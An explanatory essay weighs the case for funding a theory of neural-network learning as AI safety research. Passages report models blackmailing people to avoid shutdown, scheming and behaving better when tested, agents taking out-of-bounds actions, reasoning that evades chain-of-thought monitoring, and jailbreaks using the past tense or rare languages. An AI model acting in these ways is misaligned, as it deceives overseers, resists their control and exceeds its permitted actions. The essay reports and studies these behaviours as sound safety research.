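# Funding a theory of how neural networks learn, as a bet on AI safety

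## How neural networks are trained and what a theory of them would explain

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and a training process, not a programmer, sets those numbers. Engineers choose the program's layout, the examples it trains on and the procedure that adjusts it. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Some researchers think that nobody will control such systems reliably until a theory explains how training produces what they learn. They want funders who care about AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, to pay for that theory now. Others reply that careful experiments are enough without a theory, or that the money would do more good elsewhere, and some object that the results would mainly help the companies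 that already lead in AI.

### Weights, loss and one step of training

Deep learning means training networks that have many layers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break any such system into four ingredients. The architecture is a formula that turns an input into an output with the help of adjustable numbers, the weights. The data are examples. The task takes the form of a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on those examples. The learning rule then changes the weights to bring the loss down, and nearly always it is some version of gradient descent:

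new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The smallest possible network has one weight *w*, which multiplies its input. In this example, the training data contain a single input, 2, whose correct output is 6. The loss is the squared error, and *w* starts at 1. The network outputs 2, misses by 4 and has a loss of 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* grows, here 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the update gives *w* = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 2.28, and later steps approach 3. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would have overshot to 5.8 and raised the loss to 31.36.

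Large models repeat this step with hundreds of billions of weights and trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). An experimenter can record every weight and gradient at every step, which is why Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. Knowing the rule for each step is not enough to predict where a hundred billion interacting weights will end up, much as knowing Newton's laws is not enough to predict next month's weather.

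### Concepts, and why the data leave them open

A neural network can learn to pick out photographs of dogs without anyone writing down what a dog is. Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks* gives the usual lay picture, in which one layer responds to edges, the next combines edges into curves, later ones build shapes and textures, and the last classifies the image. Barez and colleagues recount that Zeiler and Fergus saw part of this directly in 2014, when they looked inside an image network and found edge detectors in the early layers and responses to more complex patterns further in.

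A concept, or feature, is a property of the input that a network represents internally and uses. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. On the common view, a network with a concept of "dog" has a direction in that space along which pictures of dogs lie further out than other pictures. This view is useful but not yet established, and Simon and colleagues list it among the working assumptions that a theory should test.

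A network may learn a different concept from the one its makers intended. If most of the dogs in the training photographs stand on grass, the network can identify them nearly as well by detecting grass as by detecting dogs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they already believed to be cancerous. The ink would not be there in a clinic where the network helps to make that judgement.

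Generalisation is how a trained network behaves on inputs it did not train on. Networks usually generalise well when those inputs come from the same source as the training data. They tend to generalise less well under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training.

In the ink example, the training data favoured the wrong concept, and better data would help. D'Amour and colleagues are more concerned with a failure they call underspecification, in which the right solution and several wrong ones fit the data equally well. We can show this in the toy network by adding a second input and a second weight, so that its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ represents signs of a dog and *x*₂ represents grass. In the single training example, both inputs equal 2 and the right answer is again 6, so any two weights that add up to 3 fit perfectly. But for a dog indoors, with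 inputs 2 and 0, the weights (3, 0) give 6 while the weights (0, 3) give 0.

These solutions all have the same loss, so the one gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights. Since the two inputs are equal in training, every step changes both weights by the same amount. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 1.5), and training that starts from (1, 0) ends at (2, 1). Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. We can work it out on paper in this toy case, but for real networks, according to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), matching an architecture or training method to a dataset still "largely relies on trial and error".

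In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested how differently networks can behave when they perform equally well on an ordinary test. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. A harder test included pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A copy that predicts an implication whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first will do well on the ordinary test and fail on these pairs. The copies behaved fairly consistently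 on five of the harder test's six main categories. D'Amour and colleagues later looked for the same effect in production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and found it in every one.

BERT is small by present standards, and larger models seem to reach more similar solutions from one training run to the next. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The larger models' predictions grew less alike partway through training and then more alike again, while the smaller models' predictions never became more alike again. But predictions of rare words, which have few training examples, and of content words converged less reliably than predictions of common words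 and grammatical ones.

The variety of the training data also affects what a model learns. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports an experiment in which particular tokens always filled particular roles in the training data, so a model could either learn the underlying rule or memorise which token goes where. The experimenters then tested the models with the assignments reversed. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those with a larger vocabulary had learned the rule and passed.

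Surprises of this kind also occur in products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins so often. One stage of training scores a model's outputs and reinforces those that score highly, and the score meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but as the habit grew there, it grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without the personality. The habit was harmless, but OpenAI's staff found its cause only by comparing outputs after the fact, too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. A theory of the sort its advocates want would have given some warning that a habit rewarded in one setting would spread to others, and roughly how far.

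### Four things called theory

People who argue about "theory" in this field often have different things in mind, and the oldest of them is classical learning theory, which offers worst-case guarantees. A textbook example runs as follows. If a network can compute at most *N* different functions and trains on *n* independent examples, then, whatever the source of the data, with probability at least 1 − δ

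true error ≤ training error + √((ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

Here the true error is the error rate on fresh examples from the same source. The guarantee is strong for simple models. For a network with a million 32-bit weights and 50,000 training images, the square root comes to about 15. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is correct but gives no information about the network's true error.

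*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an experiment that replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones and left the training settings unchanged. The networks still fit the labels perfectly, though they did no better than chance on new images. This is evidence against the idea that networks are simpler in practice than their number of weights suggests. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, networks with a small effective range of functions should have failed to fit random labels. The same network that can memorise random labels also generalises well when the labels are real, so a count of the possible functions cannot explain why it generalises.

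*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) disputes that this is a crisis. It argues that the tools already exist, provided one considers which functions a training method favours rather than how many the network could represent. In a family of results known as PAC-Bayes, the penalty for a function depends on how strongly the method favoured it in advance, so a network with billions of weights can still earn a meaningful guarantee if it strongly favours simple functions. That seems a fair answer to the random-label puzzle. It helps less with the question of control, because these guarantees concern new data from the training distribution, on which all 100 copies of BERT did well.

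Simon and colleagues propose the name "learning mechanics" for a theory of how typical networks behave on realistic data, rather than in the worst case. The theory is meant to make numerical predictions that experiments could refute. It is modeled on physics. Just as the ideal gas law gives the pressure in a tank without tracking individual molecules, learning mechanics aims to predict coarse quantities, such as the loss after a given amount of training, by studying how the weights move. Some of it is already useful, for instance in carrying a learning rate over from a small model to a large one. Simon and colleagues concede that such a theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. For example, it might predict how quickly the loss falls on dog photographs without showing whether the network relies on the dog to classify them.

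Singular learning theory comes from the statistician Sumio Watanabe and starts from the fact that in a neural network many settings of the weights give the same behaviour, as with all the pairs that add up to 3. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give its central formula. Each candidate solution has a cost, and the lower the cost, the more probable the solution after *n* examples:

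cost ≈ *n* × loss + λ × log *n*

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the solution's complexity. An ordinary statistical model with *d* independent weights has λ = *d*/2, and redundancy among the weights lowers it, so the two-weight network has λ = ½ instead of 1. For example, a crude solution might have a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and a more accurate one a loss of 0.10 and λ = 60. After 1,000 examples the crude solution is far ahead, because its extra loss counts against it by only 10 and its simplicity counts in its favour by about 345. The accurate solution overtakes it only at around 55,000 examples. A method of this kind can therefore settle for a while on a simple answer that is wrong, even with flawless data. However, most of the proven results describe an idealised Bayesian learner that weighs all solutions at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path. Pepin Lehalleur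 and colleagues say only that the theory has been a useful guide to what gradient descent does.

The science of deep learning is a broader label that covers experiments and rules stated in words as well as mathematics. It includes the study of the 100 BERTs and the finding that a larger vocabulary leads models to learn the rule rather than the shortcut. Someone assembling a training set could act on that finding even though it isn't a theorem.

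All of these differ from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal parts of a network and the computations they carry out, mostly after training. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. The fields overlap, since some interpretability researchers track how parts form during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how small language models learn to handle words with several meanings, shows why formation matters. Copies of one model, trained on the same text in the same order and differing only in their random starting weights, acquired the ability along much the same course, but the components responsible for it were in different layers from copy to copy. A careful description of one trained network may therefore not fit another copy, and it cannot by itself show which details arose by chance.

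### From alchemy to learning mechanics

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy, which is now the best-known slogan for the complaint that practice has moved ahead of understanding. He was accepting an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a ten-year-old paper he had written with Ben Recht. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises the charge as saying that the field relies on tricks that work well but that people understand very poorly. Yann LeCun called the charge insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*.

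In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), published within days of the speech, Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigour they chiefly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", though later writers often cite the speech as a plea for mathematics. They wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run, instead of trying things until a benchmark score went up. One of their examples was that merely changing the order in which a computer adds numbers could send gradient descent to a very different solution. They also withdrew part of their evidence, because another supposed instability had turned out to be a rounding bug.

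Boris Hanin, a mathematician who works on the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine in 2019 that "we know almost nothing about how neural networks actually work", and the article described engineers trying a thousand designs to see which worked. A few years later Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, proposed a safety agenda based on this problem in posts that urged his colleagues to study how networks come to learn particular concepts.

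In 2026, Simon and colleagues wrote that engineers still train networks with methods "discovered largely through trial and error". But they believe a theory is emerging, and they list ten open problems that they expect it to solve within a decade. Two bear directly on what a network learns. One is whether training favours simple functions in some precise sense, and if so, which sense. The other is how to define a feature mathematically.

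## The case that reliable control needs a theory of learning

Hobbhahn made an early case that AI safety depends on knowing how networks learn, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues have since made a bolder one. By alignment they mean getting an AI system to try to do what a person wants it to do. They hold that a deep understanding of how data shape a network, and of how the network then behaves, is "necessary for AI alignment". Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

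1. Developers align AI systems mainly by shaping the data that the systems train on.
2. The data shape the structure that forms inside the network, meaning its concepts and the computations that use them.
3. This structure determines how the network behaves in situations unlike its training.
4. Tests show only how the network behaves on the inputs that testers try.
5. Therefore, assurance about new situations requires knowledge of how data lead to structure and how structure leads to behaviour.

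Other advocates accept much of this argument but draw weaker conclusions. *Learning Theory*, a list of open research problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls knowing how data determine behaviour "likely a necessary step" towards high assurance that a training method will produce safe AI. Hobbhahn's position varies between posts. In one he calls the research a bet that excites him, while his technical agenda, *Science of Deep Learning*, makes the stronger claim that progress on alignment requires understanding models and their training "in much more detail than we currently do". Simon and colleagues say only that a theory could help with reliability, oversight and control.

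### From data to structure

The usual ways of aligning a language model change what it learns from. Developers either train it further on examples of the behaviour they want (fine-tuning), or ask people to compare its answers and then reinforce the kind those people prefer. Neither method writes a goal directly into the network. AISI calls data the "most accessible and acceptable lever", but also lists the architecture and the learning rate as levers, and Hobbhahn adds the amount of computing power.

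Some safety measures involve no training. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of fixing a model's output while leaving the underlying bias in place. So the first premise describes most alignment methods but not everything developers do to control a system.

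There is good evidence that data influence what forms inside a network. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite studies in which small language models first learned which word tends to follow another, then longer sequences, and later how to match nested brackets. Biderman and colleagues cite an experiment in which the grammatical complexity of the training text determined whether models learned a hierarchical rule or a surface shortcut. But the 100 copies of BERT were trained on the same data and still differed, and Biderman and colleagues describe other cases in which training runs that differed only by chance fell into groups with different internal mechanisms. A theory would therefore have to cover the whole training set-up, including the random choices.

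AISI asks for something like a phase diagram, which shows the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or steam. A diagram for neural networks would show which training conditions lead to memorising, generalising or deceptive behaviour, and which few measurements predict which of these a training run will produce. AISI also wants to know whether one intervention at a critical moment can redirect a run, or whether developers would have to steer it throughout.

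Developers can't reliably train models to meet even some modest goals. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate that US labour statistics report. Biderman and colleagues report that training it on images with the same proportions doesn't work, and neither does any other current training method. Honesty is much harder to specify and measure than a percentage that anyone can check by counting images.

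The long-term hope is to work backwards from a desired behaviour to the data that would produce it. AISI calls the imagined tool a "data distribution compiler", after the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* compares this to the way materials scientists design substances with chosen properties. One complication, according to AISI, is that a model trained on two kinds of text together might show behaviour that neither kind produces alone. If so, testing one dataset at a time would not be enough.

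### Why good data might still give the wrong solution

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think that even if developers collected perfect data, it could still fail, because the idealised Bayesian learner of singular learning theory can favour a simple wrong answer for a long time.

The reason has to do with how many settings of the weights come close to each solution. The learner spreads probability over all the settings and gives more to those with a lower loss. With *n* examples it can tell apart losses that differ by roughly 1/*n*, so what counts is how much of the space of weights lies within 1/*n* of a solution's loss. That volume shrinks roughly as (1/*n*) to the power λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. With λ = 10, a tenfold increase in data shrinks the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰. With λ = 60 the factor is 10⁶⁰. Putting the two effects together gives the earlier cost formula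 in the form of a probability:

probability of a solution ∝ e^(−*n* × loss) × *n*^(−λ)

Dividing the simple solution's probability by the complex one's and taking the natural logarithm gives the log-odds:

log-odds of the simple solution ≈ Δloss × *n* + Δλ × log *n*

Each difference is the complex solution's value minus the simple one's. The complex solution is more accurate, so Δloss is negative and the first term counts against the simple solution. It also has the higher learning coefficient, so Δλ is positive and the second term counts in the simple solution's favour. The simple solution is the more probable of the two when the log-odds are above zero.

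The crude and the accurate solution compared earlier have a loss gap of 0.01 and a learning-coefficient gap of 50, so the terms come out as follows:

| Examples (*n*) | Loss term | Complexity term | Log-odds of the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −10 | +345 | +335 |
| 5,000 | −50 | +426 | +376 |
| 50,000 | −500 | +541 | +41 |
| 54,500 | −545 | +545 | about 0 |
| 60,000 | −600 | +550 | −50 |

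The two solutions are equally probable when 0.01 × *n* = 50 × log *n*, which happens at about 54,500 examples. Up to 5,000 examples, more data makes the simple, less accurate solution more probable relative to the complex one. The switch is abrupt. At 50,000 examples the simple solution is more probable by a factor of about e⁴¹, and at 60,000 the complex one is more probable by a factor of about e⁵⁰.

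The loss gap is an average over the training data, so it is very small for a shortcut that fails only in rare situations. If the gap were 0.00001 instead of 0.01, the switch would come at around 92 million examples. This is a problem for safety because the situations that matter most may hardly occur in training.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine a developer who writes thousands of pages of specifications that together describe one consistent behaviour. A rule of thumb that satisfies the specifications on most inputs might need far fewer effective weights than behaviour that satisfies them all. They add that compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot tends to trade accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse. They also worry about real patterns in the data. For example, a very capable system might learn that people make comparatively poor decisions, and so sideline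 them without ever openly contradicting them.

However, they don't report measuring λ for aligned and misaligned behaviour, so they are only assuming that aligned behaviour is more complex. The formula also leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the learner's initial assumptions about the weights. If those terms favoured the complex solution by 100 in the example, the switch would come at about 43,000 training examples. The biggest gap is still that the result is about Bayesian inference, while real networks are trained by gradient descent, which might never reach the more probable solution. To apply the result to real training, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues have to assume that more training steps act like more examples.

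### A test on small transformers

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) looks for this trade-off in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Each training sequence had a hidden rule, a set of eight coefficients for turning an input of eight numbers into one output. The sequence gave 16 such inputs with their outputs, which had a little noise added, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. Each run drew its rules from a fixed pool of between 1 and 32,768, except for one run with an unlimited supply. The main networks had two layers and 2.65 million weights, and trained for 150,000 steps on about 154 million sequences.

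A network can solve this task by memorising the pool of rules and working out which one best fits the sequence. That gives the lowest loss in training but does badly on rules outside the pool. The alternative is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the coefficients from the sequence alone and so works for new rules too. As the pool grows, memorising it should require a more complex solution and improve accuracy less. Carroll and colleagues therefore expected networks with small pools to go straight to memorising and those with very large pools to stay with ridge regression. With pools of intermediate size, they expected networks to approach ridge regression first and shift to memorising later.

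The results broadly matched. Networks with pools of up to 128 rules ended up memorising, those with 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression, and those with 182 or 256 ended up somewhere between. With pools of 16 to 128 rules, the error on new rules fell and then rose as the network switched to memorising. The switch came at around step 2,600 with 16 rules and step 14,700 with 128. The estimated learning coefficient of the memorising networks rose with pool size, and it passed that of the general solution at about the sizes where this fall and rise in error first appeared.

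Some results did not fit the Bayesian theory. It predicts that the more accurate solution should eventually take over for any finite pool of rules, but networks trained on 362 or more rules never switched from the general method. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including too little training and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, but leave the question open. The estimated complexity of memorising also levelled off above 32 rules, when it should have kept rising. Other researchers had already observed the detour, so the theory was explaining a known pattern. It gave the order of events but not the training step at which a network would switch.

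Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about a simple but dangerous solution that further training would replace. In this experiment, the simple solution was instead the one that worked on new problems, and further training destroyed it. In other experiments, networks memorise first and later find a simpler solution that generalises. The two main terms of the formula cannot explain this pattern, known as grokking. So a developer who knows only that training favours simplicity for a while can't tell whether to stop early or keep going, because that depends on which solutions are available and how each would behave.

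### From structure to behaviour

The argument assumes that a description of a network's structure short enough for people to use will predict what the network does in new situations. This is a stronger claim than that structure determines behaviour, which is in one sense obvious, since a network's outputs follow from its weights and its input. People need the shorter description because nobody can read a hundred billion weights. This premise is the weakest of the four, because the evidence for it comes mostly from small models.

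Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this fairly directly in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks in which several rules all gave perfect accuracy in training but disagreed on other inputs. They successfully predicted which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar inputs using only its attention patterns on ordinary ones. Attention patterns show which parts of the input a transformer draws on at each point.

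But when Li and colleagues disabled parts of the networks, they found that a pattern that predicted a rule could also be suppressing it, just as fire engines are a good sign of a fire but are there to put it out. Deleting such a pattern to remove a bad rule might therefore have strengthened the rule. These results support the advocates' case on control, which depends on knowing what causes what, but weaken their case on prediction, because Li and colleagues could forecast behaviour without a causal account.

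Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suspect that safety training often creates shallow structures that sit on top of a model's abilities and break more easily than the abilities do. Biderman and colleagues cite signs of this. Further training on harmless data can undo a model's safety training, and people have bypassed it by asking for forbidden information in the past tense or in a language that is rare in the training data. These failures show that the training did not generalise as intended, though it might have been possible to prevent them without a theory of learning.

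Simon and colleagues expect less from mathematics. They describe a psychology of networks, the study of a model's goals and personality, alongside the physics and the biology, and they place learning mechanics furthest from it. They expect learning mechanics to help mainly by checking the assumptions of interpretability, for example that a concept occupies a small part of the network or that only a few concepts are active at once. On this view, even with a successful theory of training, researchers would still need a successful science of interpretability to predict what a system would do.

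### What tests leave out

Hobbhahn's case rests more on the limits of testing than on the effects of data. He is most concerned about abilities that appear only in larger models, especially deception, where a system seems aligned but pursues other goals when it gets the chance. If one model is honest and another a hundred times larger is deceptive, both will pass the same tests, so the results won't distinguish them. Hobbhahn would like researchers to be able to predict such abilities before training, starting with simple ones such as adding two-digit numbers.

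He now heads Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for this kind of behaviour, and his argument has become more specific there. Apollo's *We Need A Science of Scheming* (2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of unintended and misaligned goals. Models often behave better when they think someone is testing them, and this can corrupt training as well as testing. If a model answers honestly because it has worked out what the grader wants, the reward reinforces working out what the grader wants as well as answering honestly. Apollo's researchers also think that detection after training may come too late, because a capable schemer would evade their methods and merely creating one might be dangerous. They conclude that developers will eventually need to know in advance which training conditions lead to scheming.

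Apollo's proposal is largely experimental. Its researchers want to find "scaling laws of scheming", modelled on the simple formulas that already predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training. They plan to create small cases in which models are rewarded for guessing the grader's wishes, and to measure how the habit spreads as models grow. By May 2026, this work had replaced scheming tests as the focus of Apollo's research, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). In July, Apollo reported finding, by measurement and without a mathematical theory of learning, that reinforcement learning of the kind used for real products makes models more inclined to seek reward.

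AISI and Simon and colleagues want different things from a theory. Learning mechanics is meant to predict what happens on average. AISI warns that safety arguments about average behaviour give little assurance when an attacker can push a model into rare, unsafe states. A model that answers a billion questions a day and is honest 99.9999% of the time will give a thousand dishonest answers daily, and an attacker can search for the questions that produce them. AISI therefore includes worst-case guarantees in its list of problems. It also asks how long the effects of safety training last when a system keeps learning in use, since a guarantee from the end of training gives little assurance if the behaviour fades after a week with users.

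### Hobbhahn's bet and his doubts

Hobbhahn also complains that the field's incentives create a "capability-to-understanding gap". Many machine-learning papers enlarge or slightly change an earlier model and present a table of better benchmark scores. They may mention a theoretical reason for the change, but most don't test whether it is correct. Reviewers ask for the tables, so researchers supply them, and the field's ability to build models grows faster than its understanding of them. Hobbhahn thinks this would be fine if models could never become dangerous. He doesn't measure the gap, but the incentives he describes would explain why outside funding might be needed.

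He would accept a rule stated in words rather than equations if it predicts well, and he expects most of the early work to be experiments that establish when something happens and when it doesn't. He leaves out some questions that theorists care about, such as how one version of gradient descent differs from another, which seems to him only vaguely relevant to alignment and already well studied. A funder persuaded by his case would therefore support work on how networks acquire goals and dangerous abilities, rather than deep-learning theory as a whole.

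Hobbhahn describes the agenda as a bet that the important risks will come from neural networks trained by some form of gradient descent, and that understanding those networks will provide the insights needed for alignment. He expects deep learning to last at least another decade. Many academics who are wary of talk about AI catastrophe already want to understand networks better, so the work could attract people who would not otherwise join a safety project. He treats this as a bonus, because an agenda should above all have a promising path to alignment.

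He lists four reasons for doubt:

- Other alignment agendas might be more promising.
- The main difficulty might have little to do with neural networks, and come instead from agency as such or from specifying the right goal.
- Universities and companies already work on many of these questions, so extra effort from safety researchers might add little.
- Progress has been slow, and basic questions about why networks generalise remain open after many years.

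The doubt about goals is the most damaging to the claim that a theory of learning would bring control. AISI makes the same point, noting that a system that generalises perfectly is still dangerous if its objective conflicts with human values. A complete account of how training turns data into behaviour would help a developer get the behaviour that the training rewards, but it would not help much if the developer had rewarded the wrong behaviour. The worry about neglect is a separate problem, because a funder needs to know what extra money would add, however important the subject is.

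### Regulating something that nobody can describe

Simon and colleagues expect that powerful AI will need some regulation, and they write that "it is difficult to regulate a technology that we cannot clearly describe". A speed limit works because the driver and the police can both measure speed. We have no comparable measure of a network's tendency to deceive, but a theory might provide one by identifying which variables matter.

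This argument is more convincing for some rules than for others. A government can require companies to test their models, report accidents and guard against theft without knowing how networks learn. It can also use a rough stand-in for danger, such as the computing power used in training. A theory would matter more for rules about how models are trained. For instance, a ban on training methods that tend to produce deceptive systems would be hard to enforce unless regulators could show which methods those were.

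### Whether "necessary" follows

Even if all four premises are true, they do not establish that a theory of learning is necessary. People who think experiment is enough can accept every premise and rely on other methods. If structure determines behaviour, a developer could try to read the structure of the finished network, which takes good interpretability tools but not an account of how training produced that structure. A developer could also limit what the system can do, so that it causes little harm whatever it has learned. The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that researchers can sometimes find a reliable warning sign without knowing why it works.

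Apollo's argument does the most to close this gap. If creating a capable schemer is itself dangerous, inspecting the finished network is too late, and developers need to predict the results of training runs before starting them. They could try fitting a curve to earlier runs, as they already do for loss. But that requires measuring scheming accurately, which gets harder as models get better at hiding it. The curve might also fail when training methods change. An explanation of the curve's shape would give developers some idea of when to stop trusting it. This is a good reason to think a theory could become necessary for systems that can deceive their testers, but a much weaker reason to think that ordinary products need one or that it must be mathematical.

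Biderman and colleagues defend a version of the case that doesn't assume a theory of learning is necessary for control. They want a science of training that first lets developers predict a model's properties, then correct a run during training, and finally design training to produce the properties they want. Each ability would be useful before the next is available, since a reliable prediction alone can spare developers a failed run. They present this science as a supplement to practical safeguards. They also acknowledge that someone could predict a property by curve-fitting, or find a working recipe by trial and error, without understanding why either method works. They regard that as a scientific failure, but a funder who cares only about safety might be satisfied with it, provided the prediction or the recipe kept working on the next generation of models.

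Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues rely mainly on historical examples, including steam engines, to answer the view that experiment is enough. To the objection that networks may be too complicated to understand, they reply that interpretability has already found meaningful structure in large models. But they concede that the degree of understanding that safety requires may be out of reach. If safety requires a theory that might never arrive, or might arrive too late, their argument supports holding back the most powerful systems at least as strongly as it supports funding theory. If a theory is useful but not necessary, the case for funding it depends on how it compares with other uses of the money.

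## The case that such research is unnecessary or wasteful

Critics of funding a theory of learning object for different reasons. Some think experiments will be enough. Others think neural networks are too complicated to understand as well as safety would require, or that a theory of weights and gradients describes them at the wrong level. Still others expect a theory to help a little but see better uses for the money. Critics may also mean either that theory has not helped yet, which a single useful result could disprove, or that it cannot help, which requires an argument about what neural networks are like.

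### Experiment without theory

Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, answered Rahimi's "alchemy" speech the next day (Synced, 2017). He argued that in the history of technology, the working device has almost always come before the theory. People had telescopes before a theory of optics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists left to themselves choose simple phenomena, and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice.

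LeCun also had an old grievance that machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked well on many problems, because nobody could guarantee that training them would converge. The researchers preferred methods that came with proofs. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

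LeCun supported theoretical work, writing that the field needed better understanding and telling Rahimi to work on the theory instead of complaining. He objected to people who refuse to use a method until they have a theory of it, and a funder can pay for theory without rejecting such methods. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi replied that "math for math's sake won't help" and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that experts could use to teach newcomers. LeCun's street light comparison is still a fair warning, because theorists do much of their work on models they chose for being solvable. A deep linear network, for example, has many layers but can only compute weighted sums of its inputs. Simon and colleagues regard such models as a source of intuition, and they list a solvable model of genuinely deep, nonlinear learning among their open problems.

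*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, and speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar one. In each case, the built-in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress.

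Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite Sutton when describing the view that experiment is enough because machine learning reached its present abilities with essentially no theory of how networks generalise. But Sutton opposed programming a machine with its designers' ideas about chess or vision, and a theory of why gradient descent reaches one solution rather than another need not add any such ideas. He wanted designers to build in only general methods of discovery, and a theory of learning would explain how those methods behave.

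Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and urges researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If he is right, a theory might explain how networks learn without giving a usable account of what a particular network has learned.

LeCun and Sutton were writing about performance. The best evidence that experiment is enough for safety comes from *Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic measures alignment with automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to get the model under test to misbehave and another judges the transcript. Researchers give the first system a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models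 improved at around the same time.

Leike stresses how simple the remedies were. Earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers made some examples of good behaviour, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for training the reward, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero. They did not need a theory of generalisation to do this.

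OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes it a principle to learn about safety by releasing systems and studying them, "rather than just theoretical principles". *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a more reluctant version of the argument. It says that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation and is unlikely to develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. It concludes that being able to check alignment methods by experiment is, for now, arguably even more important than the methods themselves. Pachocki's point is that nobody should count on having a theory in time, which leaves open whether one would help.

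Leike and Pachocki also give the best replies. Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, improving a model will be more like raising its score on a test that they can't look at and don't fully trust. He hopes that before then they will have built an AI system that does alignment research as well as people do, so that they can hand it the harder problem.

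Pachocki reports that OpenAI's main check on its models, monitoring their chain of thought, is already weakening. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI tries not to train on this reasoning so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. However, models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki mentions an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in which OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but took other out-of-bounds actions, so their training had carried over only partly to a new situation.

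*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models tend to be better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, rejects OpenAI's principle altogether. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that a developer facing a decent chance of extinction should wait until it knows how to avoid it.

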